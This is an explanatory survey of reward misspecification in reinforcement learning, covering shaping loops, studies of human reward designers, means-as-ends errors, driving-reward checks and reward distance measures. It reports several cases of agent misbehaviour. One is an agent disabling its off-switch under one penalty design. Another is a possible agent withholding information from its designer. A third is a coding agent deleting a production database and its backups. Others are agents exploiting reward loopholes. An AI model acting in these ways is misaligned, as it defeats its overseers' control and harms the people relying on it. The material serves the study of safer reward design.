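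Even when a suitable λ exists, the designer may have trouble finding it. Suppose the delivery robot's run ends when it delivers the parcel, after which it can earn nothing on any auxiliary reward. The penalty for the last step is then the full λ. The long route scores 4 − λ and standing still scores 0, so the robot delivers the parcel without breaking the vase only if λ is between about 3.3 and 4. A cautious designer might start at 10 and halve λ until the robot does something useful. At 5 the robot still doesn't move, and at 2.5 it delivers the parcel but breaks the vase.

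Finally, the method assumes that doing nothing is safe. This is reasonable for a delivery robot in a corridor but not for an agent driving on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues observe that in such cases designers would need a different safe policy for comparison, and that writing one is hard.

They also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer, instead of subtracting it from the reward. The delivery robot would stop before the vase and ask for permission to break it, but it wouldn't ask about every square on the long route. The robot would decide when to ask based on how large a change it might cause, which the coding agents failed to do.

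### Releasing an agent in stages

A designer who can't find out everything in advance can plan to learn more once the agent is in use. In staged deployment, the designer releases the agent in a limited setting, watches what it does, revises the reward and then extends its use. The delivery robot might spend its first week on one corridor where the only vases are cheap. If it breaks one, the designer learns that the floor plan left something out, and can revise the reward before the robot goes near the owner's valuable vase.

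This corresponds to the planned renegotiation of contracts that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. The designer must weigh the risk of releasing an agent with a faulty reward now against the drawbacks of waiting for better information. Early release makes more sense when the agent's mistakes are easy to repair and people will notice them quickly.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, worked out how an agent should behave if it will learn the true reward only later. Let p be the chance at each step that the designer reveals it. Until then, the agent should act as if its reward for being in state s were

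R′(s) = (1 − p) × average R(s) + p × average V(s)

Both averages are taken over the rewards that might be the true one, and V(s) is the best return the agent could earn from s if it knew the true reward. The agent also discounts later rewards by an extra factor of 1 − p at each step. If p is close to 0, the agent should maximise the average reward, as in ordinary planning under uncertainty. As p rises, keeping options open matters more, because the agent will soon know how to use them.

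To test whether attainable utility preservation helps in this setting, Turner and colleagues then compared an agent that used it with one that didn't on 1,000 random true rewards, each revealed after 10 steps. The agent that used the method did better on 78% of the rewards in the world with the crate, but on only 49% in the world with the person, and they were unsure why the results differed. A random reward is unlikely to resemble what a real designer wants, so neither figure predicts how often the method would help in practice.

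Revision also requires that people can still correct the agent. An agent that tries to keep as many options as possible may resist correction, since being switched off removes nearly all of them. This is why the penalty in *Conservative Agency* counts gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling an off-switch counts as a gain because it leaves the agent able to do more than if it had done nothing and been shut down. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the switch. It also did so when the penalty compared the effects of a single step, because shutdown was still a step away and doing nothing for one step looked harmless. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that an agent able to predict a revision might withhold information from the designer to preserve its current reward.

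The boundary around each stage must also be enforced. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where a coding agent was reportedly working in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. Nothing in its instructions enforced that limit, and the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups. Ji and colleagues recommend that the operating system block destructive commands or require outside confirmation, so that the protection doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

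## Mistakes in turning a known goal into a reward

Asking questions helps a designer who lacks a fact, but it does little for one who has the facts and misjudges how the agent will respond to the reward. The designer who set the vase penalty at 1 made this kind of mistake, and comparing the returns of the two routes would have exposed it. People trained in reinforcement learning make similar mistakes, even on tasks not much bigger than the delivery robot's.

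### Progress rewards that pay for going in circles

Suppose the delivery robot rarely finds the right door early in training, so it seldom receives the 10 points for arriving and learns slowly. Its designer adds a bonus of 3 points for every step that brings it nearer to the door. Researchers call this reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning. A step away from the door earns no bonus, and the robot still loses 1 point for every step.

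A step forward now earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the robot gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back. Delivering the parcel by the short route earns 4 × 2 + 10 = 18 points. The robot can earn more than that in under 40 steps by going back and forth in the corridor, without ever delivering the parcel.

A lower discount factor γ can hide the fault. When the robot is one step from the door, arriving is worth 3 − 1 + 10 = 12, while stepping back and forth forever is worth (2γ − 1) / (1 − γ²), which is about 4 at γ = 0.9 and about 49 at γ = 0.99. A designer who tests the reward at γ = 0.9 sees a working robot, but could later raise γ to 0.99 and get one that never delivers.

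*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses the same bonus and step cost to explain a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

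The robot's designer knew the goal, the building and the penalty for each step, and could have found the loop just by adding up the points for one step forward and one step back. A faultless designer with the same knowledge would have avoided the loop, so this is a design mistake. One repair is to subtract 3 points for every step away from the door, so that a round trip loses 2 points. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this kind of balance. A method called potential-based shaping guarantees it.

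### What thirty trained designers wrote

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. In practice, designers tend to adjust the reward until the agent performs well and learns quickly. Of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus to the reward of one of the book's agents.

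Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for a task called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from the simulated creature that Singh and colleagues had used. The participants came from four American research universities. Eighteen were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth.

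As in the original, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and success is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. In this version the agent lives for 200 steps and can move, eat or drink at each one. Walls block some of the paths between the food and the water. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. The best policy is to eat until it becomes thirsty, walk to the water, drink and walk back to the food.

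Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have used the measure of success as the reward, giving 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants shaped their rewards instead.

The food and water changed corners each time a participant trained a new agent, and the reward was supposed to work for any placement. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy under each submitted reward and comparing its score with that of the best policy for the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the right result when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

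The researchers computed the policies directly instead of training agents, so poor learning can't explain these failures. Missing information doesn't explain them well either, since participants knew what counted as success and how the grid worked. Some may never have trained an agent on the hardest layout, but a faultless designer would have allowed for it. Grid size may have mattered. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid. In the hardest layout, 4 of the 12 rewards for the larger grid worked, compared with 10 of the 18 for the smaller one.

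### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest a cause. At some point, 83% of them judged how good each state was and gave it a number to match. One ranked the states this way and then, for a state in the middle, decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value". Only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate or how often the agent would visit each state.

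Participant P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst was better than avoiding hunger. The table shows the resulting reward, the reward from another participant, P23, and the measure of success.

| State of the agent | Measure of success | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
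| thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

P25's numbers look reasonable one at a time, but the agent adds them up. A rough average shows the effect. With a 10% chance of thirst at each step, the agent eats for about 10 steps before it has to leave. If the water is n steps away, it then walks n steps at −1 and, after drinking, n steps back at 0.3. Its average reward per step is

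(10 × 1 − n × 1 + n × 0.3) / (10 + 2n)

On the 4 × 4 grid, the food and water are 3 steps apart in the easiest layout and 9 in the hardest. The formula gives about 0.49 for a distance of 3 and 0.13 for a distance of 9. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step if drinking always prevents thirst. If it still gets thirsty on 10% of those steps, it earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17. Both values are higher than 0.13, so the agent earns more by never eating when the food is 9 steps away.

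This estimate ignores discounting and the 200-step limit. It also leaves out the step spent drinking, the −0.35 when the agent becomes thirsty while eating, and the chance of becoming thirsty again on the way back to the food. The last matters most, because the agent has only about a 39% chance of finishing a 9-step walk without becoming thirsty. Including these three effects lowers the averages to roughly 0.3 and −0.1, so eating is barely worthwhile even in the easiest layout. Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for P25's reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

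P23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food, yet its own reward function gave 0.5 for that state. This reward function worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Even if a reward's best policy is the one the designer wants, an agent may have trouble learning from that reward. Singh and colleagues define the best reward for a particular learning agent, and a different agent may need a different reward. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer tried, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

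To measure how much this matters, they trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, with ten agents for each. They then ranked the reward functions by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training. Changing the discount factor γ or the learning rate almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The correlation was 0.07 between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8, and 0.11 between those at two different learning rates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under one reward function, agents were not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but only about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

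Changing the discount factor, γ, can also change which policy is best, so comparing discount factors doesn't isolate ease of learning. The 0.11 is clearer evidence of overfitting, because changing the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best. Switching algorithms also had large effects. Out of a possible million, one participant's reward scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C.

In the user study, 22 people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues judged that 15 of them (68%) had overfit. Each of the 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. For example, participant P20 discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

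This test counts overfitting broadly because it ignores the algorithm and settings that participants submitted with their rewards. The contest judged all of these together, so some of the 15 may have chosen sensibly for the contest. Such a reward would cause trouble if someone reused it with another algorithm or used it to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to specify the task and another that designers can tune to help the agent learn.

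### Rewarding means as ends

P25 rewarded the agent in Hungry Thirsty for not being thirsty, as if that were a goal in itself. Avoiding thirst does matter, but only because an agent that isn't thirsty can walk to the food and eat. It adds nothing to the measure of success on its own.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analysed this error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguished the reward of a state, which counts only what is good about being there, from its value, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards. They proved that mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

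Their three-state example can be adapted to the delivery robot. The robot gets a reward of 0 while it waits for a parcel, which arrives at each step with probability ε (epsilon). It gets a reward of −1 for each step it carries a parcel, and it can either deliver the parcel at the next step or keep holding it. Delivery gives a reward of M, and the robot then goes back to waiting. The aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

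Let M be 20 and ε be 1/100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average: 100 waiting, one carrying and one delivering. Suppose the designer wants to encourage the robot to pick up parcels, and so sets the reward for carrying to 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | Average true reward | Average written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver each parcel | (20 − 1) / 102 = 0.19 | (20 + 1) / 102 = 0.21 |
| Pick up one parcel and hold it forever | −1 | 1 |

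Under the written reward, holding the parcel earns almost five times as much as delivering parcels, even though no policy does worse under the true reward. Setting the reward for carrying slightly too high is enough to cause this problem. Holding earns more than delivering once the written reward for carrying exceeds about 0.2, a hundredth of the reward for delivery.

Marklund and colleagues describe the written reward as a mixture:

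written reward = (1 − c) × true reward + c × value

The share of value in the mixture is c. Adding a constant to the reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. In the parcel example, carrying a parcel has a value about 18.6 higher than waiting for one, because delivery is one step away. A written reward of 1 for carrying corresponds to a c of about 0.1, which is above the value of about 0.06 at which the robot starts to hold its parcel. The theorem covers every c above 0. If c stays above a fixed positive minimum, however small, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy the best one under the written reward.

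This environment is risky because the robot can't return often to the state with the highest reward, but can stay as long as it likes in a state that leads there and has a reward well below average. Hungry Thirsty roughly fits this description when the food and water are far apart, because the agent has to stop eating and walk a long way when it gets thirsty, but can drink at every step once it reaches the water. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in many environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also think their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real rewards.

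### Why learned rewards can inherit the error

Designers who can't write a good reward often learn one from people's choices. A person compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to many such choices. A common method assumes that the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards within the clips. This formula leaves out anything the person expects to happen after a clip ends.

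In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 for each step. One clip shows it taking one step away from the treasure, and another shows it taking two steps towards it. The total reward is −1 for the first clip and −2 for the second, so a formula that compares total rewards predicts that people will favour the step in the wrong direction. Most people would presumably choose the clip that brings the robot closer. Similarly, someone comparing two chess positions will consider who is likely to win.

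The effect is easy to see when both clips start in the same state and show one step each. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the comparison depends only on the states where the clips end. If the person judges these states by their value, the program will fit the choices by assigning that value as a reward. Marklund and colleagues proved that, with enough comparisons of this kind linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which means that c in the mixture is 1.

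For the parcel robot, this method would learn a reward for carrying about 18.6 higher than the reward for waiting, and a reward for delivering about 19.8 higher. If waiting counts as 0, a robot that delivers parcels earns (18.6 + 19.8) / 102, or about 0.38 per step, while one that holds a parcel forever earns 18.6 per step. With ε at 1/100, holding earns more than delivering for any M above about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues say still leads to severe misalignment.

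The error here is the designer's assumption about how people choose. The people who compared the clips did nothing wrong, because each picked the clip with better prospects. The error is missing information if the designer could not have known that people look ahead, and a design mistake if the designer knew but used the usual formula anyway. A design mistake is now more likely, since researchers observed in 2017 that learned rewards reflect anticipated rewards.

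Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in agents that other researchers trained on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits the explanation, though Marklund and colleagues proposed it afterwards and didn't test it with a new experiment. They give a different explanation for an agent in Private Eye that paced below a suspect's window. It sometimes jumped and missed, so the learned reward was probably given for almost catching the suspect.

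Their hypothetical practical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then builds up to longer periods. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might give reward for each short success. Since a cured patient needs no more treatment and so yields no more reward, this would encourage the AI to repeat the first exercise indefinitely. The provider could fix this once someone noticed it, but the AI might then start repeating another intermediate step.

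Marklund and Van Roy propose a choice formula that adds the person's estimate of future reward to each clip's total. The program then learns the reward and the estimate as separate functions. Under their assumptions, this recovers a suitable reward even if the person has false beliefs about the environment, such as thinking that a robot leaving the left side of the grid reappears on the right. The method also addresses one source of missing information, but it still relies on a model of how people choose.

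### Rewards written by non-experts

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without special training could write rewards. In the main test, 15 people recruited online watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward, each meant to produce the behaviour shown. The goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end. The reward was a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true.

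Rani and colleagues count a specification as correct if the behaviour in the video is one of the best possible under it. A correct specification is underspecified if some other behaviour is equally good under it. It is overspecified if it singles out the intended behaviour but a smaller specification would too. The size of a reward is the number of scores that aren't zero. A vase penalty of exactly 2 is misspecified under Mechergui and Sreedharan's stricter definition, but Rani and colleagues would count it as a correct but underspecified way to ask for the long route.

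Of the 45 rewards that participants wrote, 21 (47%) were correct. Of these, 16 were overspecified (they included too much), 4 were underspecified (they left out too much) and only 1 was minimal. Rani and colleagues had expected underspecification to be more common than overspecification. An overspecified reward still produces the intended behaviour, but it can rule out other good solutions.

Participants did much worse with goals, getting 8 of 45 (18%) right. The most common error was listing something that was true only partway through the task. For example, someone might write that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. Like P25's reward for avoiding thirst, this treats a means as an end. Including an intermediate step in a goal makes the task impossible to complete, whereas a reward can include points for such a step and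 still lead to the right behaviour.

The researchers then changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, and tested five people on the same three tasks. Of the 15 answers for each method, 11 goals (73%) and 10 rewards (67%) were correct. With so few people, the difference between goals and rewards means little, but the large improvement in goals suggests that many of the original errors came from missing information, because participants hadn't noticed that a fact was no longer true. In another variant, 15 people specified one navigation task by scoring only facts, not actions, and two-thirds succeeded with each method.

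Writing rewards was also harder than writing goals. In the main test, participants took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal, and they rated rewards as more mentally demanding. Reading a reward was easier than writing one. A separate group of 15 people saw a finished reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos correctly 91% of the time. This may be weak evidence that they could foresee an exploit, since the researchers had already supplied the possible behaviours.

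### The limits of small test worlds

In a small grid world, researchers can compute the best policy for a reward and compare it with a known measure of success. They can then tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from poor learning, which is much harder in a large task. Booth and colleagues note that their method wouldn't readily apply when designers have trouble specifying the measure of success itself, which happens often.

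The failure rates don't apply to real projects. Booth and colleagues studied one task and gave each participant an hour, while a professional team can spend weeks watching its agents and have colleagues review the reward. But real rewards often have many more than four terms, and their designers may be unable to compute the best policy. The 47% for trained participants in the hardest layout also isn't comparable to the 47% for non-experts, because the trained participants needed a reward that worked wherever the food and water were, while the non-experts only had to reproduce one behaviour in one setting.

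The choice of test world also determines which mistakes can appear. Rani and colleagues used predictable tasks in which the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop, so their participants couldn't repeat the error in the bicycle experiment. A reward made of four numbers offers few opportunities for the coding faults that can affect large training runs.

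## Checking a reward function for mistakes

Designers can find many mistakes in a reward function before an agent starts to learn, even when they can't compute the best policy for it. They can do this with arithmetic and a few judgements from someone who knows the task. Other mistakes appear only in a trained agent's behaviour.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The delivery robot walked back and forth because it received a bonus of 3 points for each step towards the door but lost only the usual 1 point for a step away. The bonus also rewarded detours. If the 6-step route had one step away from the door and five towards it, it earned 5 × 2 − 1 + 10 = 19 points, while the 4-step route earned 18.

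Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. For each move from s to s′, the agent receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state earns a bonus, and the agent pays it back if it returns.

Suppose the potential is −3 times the number of steps to the door, and γ is 1. This produces the balanced bonus, which adds 3 for a step towards the door and subtracts 3 for a step away, so the robot no longer gains by going back and forth. The short route returns 10 − 4 + 12 = 18 and the long route returns 10 − 6 + 12 = 16. The gap is 2, the same as without the bonus. Klassen repairs a similar example with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the way to the goal.

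The method works because the potentials cancel. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step, so only the first and last terms remain. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

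Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added bonus can change the best policy in some environment. A designer who uses one therefore needs a separate argument that it is safe for the task.

The cancellation requires the γ in the bonus to match the one in training. When γ is 1, the potential at the end of a run also matters, because Φ(s_T) isn't discounted. Suppose someone closes the long route, so that the robot can only break the vase, which is worth −2 to the owner, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. With the correct penalty of 8 in its reward, the robot should stay. But the short route earns 12 points of shaping and staying earns none, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer can prevent this by giving every ending the same potential, including a run that times out. At γ = 0.9 the problem doesn't arise, because a robot that stays put forever receives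 0.9 × (−12) + 12 = 1.2 points of shaping at each step, and the discounted sum of these is also 12.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox warns that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping. One is that the agent stores a separate value for every state in a table, as Q-learning does, instead of estimating values with a neural network. Knox also cites a proof that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting Q-learning with different estimates in that table, so the designer's hint changes where learning begins without changing what counts as success.

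Potentials also help when a designer has rewarded a means as if it were an end. The parcel robot that earned 1 point for every step it carried a parcel did best by never delivering it. If the designer instead gives the state of carrying a parcel a potential of 2, the robot gains 2 points when it picks up a parcel and loses them when it delivers it, so it earns nothing extra by keeping the parcel. But shaping can't correct mistakes in the original reward. If the designer typed +8 for a broken vase, the robot still learns to break vases, and shaping may make it learn this sooner.

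### Eight checks from research on self-driving cars

Many published rewards include shaping without any such guarantee. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They examined 10 of them closely, usually corresponding with their authors, and developed eight sanity checks for reward functions.

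| Check | What the designer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | rewards for how to drive instead of for outcomes, with no proof that they are safe | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Preference order | two drives that the reward ranks differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same | 9 of 9 too lenient |
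| Learnable loopholes | bad habits in trained agents that the reward encourages | none catastrophic |
| Missing attributes | outcomes that matter but earn or cost nothing | not counted |
| Redundant attributes | one outcome that the reward counts twice | not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | changes made only because they helped an agent score better | 8 of 8 that described their process |
| Incomplete description | unstated reward terms, ending rules, discount factor or step length | 9 of 10 |

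A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

Shaping terms in these papers rewarded the car for keeping to the centre of its lane, for overtaking, or for not changing lanes. These are often good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

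To check the preference order, the designer picks two runs that people would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine papers, and in seven the crash scored higher. One of these rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage, so a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 501 points and staying parked earned 0. (Another of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

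The same check can expose subtler mistakes. A natural way to reward progress is by the share of the route covered, which adds up to 1 over a full trip. Under this reward, a service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second service for their own commutes. But the check exposes a mistake only if someone thinks of a pair of runs that reveals it, and a reward that passes on one pair may still fail on another.

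The check for missing attributes comes closest to finding missing information. If a driving reward counts progress but not the passengers' experience, the car may learn to accelerate and brake harshly. Knox and colleagues list attributes that a driving reward might need, including fuel, wear on the vehicle, obedience to the law and effects on people outside the car. A list like this helps a designer who forgot an attribute, but only if whoever wrote the list knew about it.

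### Calculating the crash rate a reward permits

Two of the nine rewards ranked staying parked above a drive that was certain to end in a crash. But real driving involves only a chance of crashing, so Knox and colleagues calculated how large that chance could be before a reward favoured staying parked.

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gave 1 point for getting across, subtracted 10 for a collision, and subtracted 0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and that a crash happens halfway through. A car that doesn't move reaches the time limit of 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

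| Run | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Staying put | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

If the car crashes on a fraction q of its attempts, driving and staying put earn the same when

(1 − q) × 0.8 + q × (−10.1) = −1

which gives q = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 16.5%. Under this reward, a car that crashes on 16% of its crossings does better than one that never moves. That is about one crash for every five successes, or one every 110 metres.

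The permitted crash rate also depends on the time limit. Some scenarios in the same paper had a limit of 60 seconds. Staying put then loses 3 points instead of 1, which raises the permitted crash rate to 3.8 / 10.9, or about 35%, on the same assumptions and with the same collision penalty. This is why the last check in the table requires a complete description of the task. To permit no more than one crash in 1,000 attempts under the 20-second limit, the designer would need a collision penalty of about 1,800.

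The strictest of the nine rewards permitted a crash about once per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Their figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and leave out the discounting that nearly all the papers used in training. But those assumptions would have to be enormously wrong for any of these rewards to look safe.

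A heavy penalty for crashing may teach a half-trained car never to move, since at that stage it would crash if it did. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or starting with a light penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Raising the penalty this way is a form of shaping, but it ends before training does, so the final reward is the right one. To choose the true value, a designer could express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million.

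### Comparing the reward's ranking with a person's

A check on one pair of runs gives a yes or no. The coefficient that measures how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, extends this to many pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

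P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the person. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The delivery robot's owner ranks the long route first, standing still second and the short route last. With a vase penalty of 1, the reward function puts only one of the three pairs in the same order as the owner does, so P is 1, Q is 2, and the coefficient is (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33.

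| Written reward for a broken vase | Long route | Standing still | Short route | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| −3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | −0.33 |
| +8 | 4 | 0 | 14 | −0.33 |

A penalty of 3 is enough to make the long route the best policy. But the reward is still higher for breaking the vase than for standing still, so a half-trained robot might break it. The coefficient of 0.33 indicates this risk.

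The penalty of 1 and the mistyped +8 get the same coefficient because the coefficient depends only on the order of the returns. Adding a fourth behaviour separates them. Suppose the robot wanders for 8 steps and breaks the vase, which is worth 10 − 8 − 8 = −6 to the owner. With the penalty of 1, this run returns 1, so the reward now agrees with the owner on three of six pairs and the coefficient is 0. With the +8, the run returns 10 and the coefficient stays at −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise designers to include different kinds of runs, for example from agents partly trained on several different rewards. In the Hungry Thirsty task, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, so a person may not have to rank many runs.

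The coefficient also applies to gambles. In another of their examples, a successful drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. A person with that preference agrees with the reward on five of the six pairs that these four options form, and the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

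Two small studies suggest that the coefficient helps designers. In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. They rated the work as less demanding with the coefficients. But the "expert" ranking used to compute the coefficients came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained none of the errors a real expert might make.

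*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task, in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation where a craft has to land on a pad between two flags. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's preference in each pair, and each clip's return under their current weights. Six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five.

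The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but it comes from very few participants. The 20% average had a standard error of 20 points, which is consistent with one participant whose agents nearly always succeeded and four whose agents nearly always failed. The group without the coefficient could have worked it out from the returns on their screens, so the benefit apparently came from having a single score to improve. The coefficient saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without. Muslimani and colleagues also assumed that the eight features were enough to express the goal. If an important feature had been missing, adjusting the weights could not have supplied it.

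### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer may want to check whether a reward function is equivalent to one they already trust, for example after shaping the original or after a colleague has recoded it from the same specification. Two reward functions can assign very different values and still have the same best policy, so subtracting one from the other won't settle the question.

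Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores differences of this kind. The first step removes any potential-based shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, taken over random actions and random next states, and let m be the average of m(s) over all states. EPIC replaces each reward by

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm

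If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does m(s), and the two changes cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions (moves from one state to another), and converts it to a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0, uncorrelated ones at about 0.71 and opposite ones at 1.

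In one example from Gleave and colleagues, two rewards for a 3 × 3 grid lead to the same best path as long as the agent always moves where it intends to, so watching trained agents there would not reveal that the rewards differ. The distance between the rewards is 0.27 because, on a slippery floor, one of them makes it worth taking a longer path away from a cliff. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is correct, even in a new environment. The proof requires the sample to cover the transitions that the agents will make.

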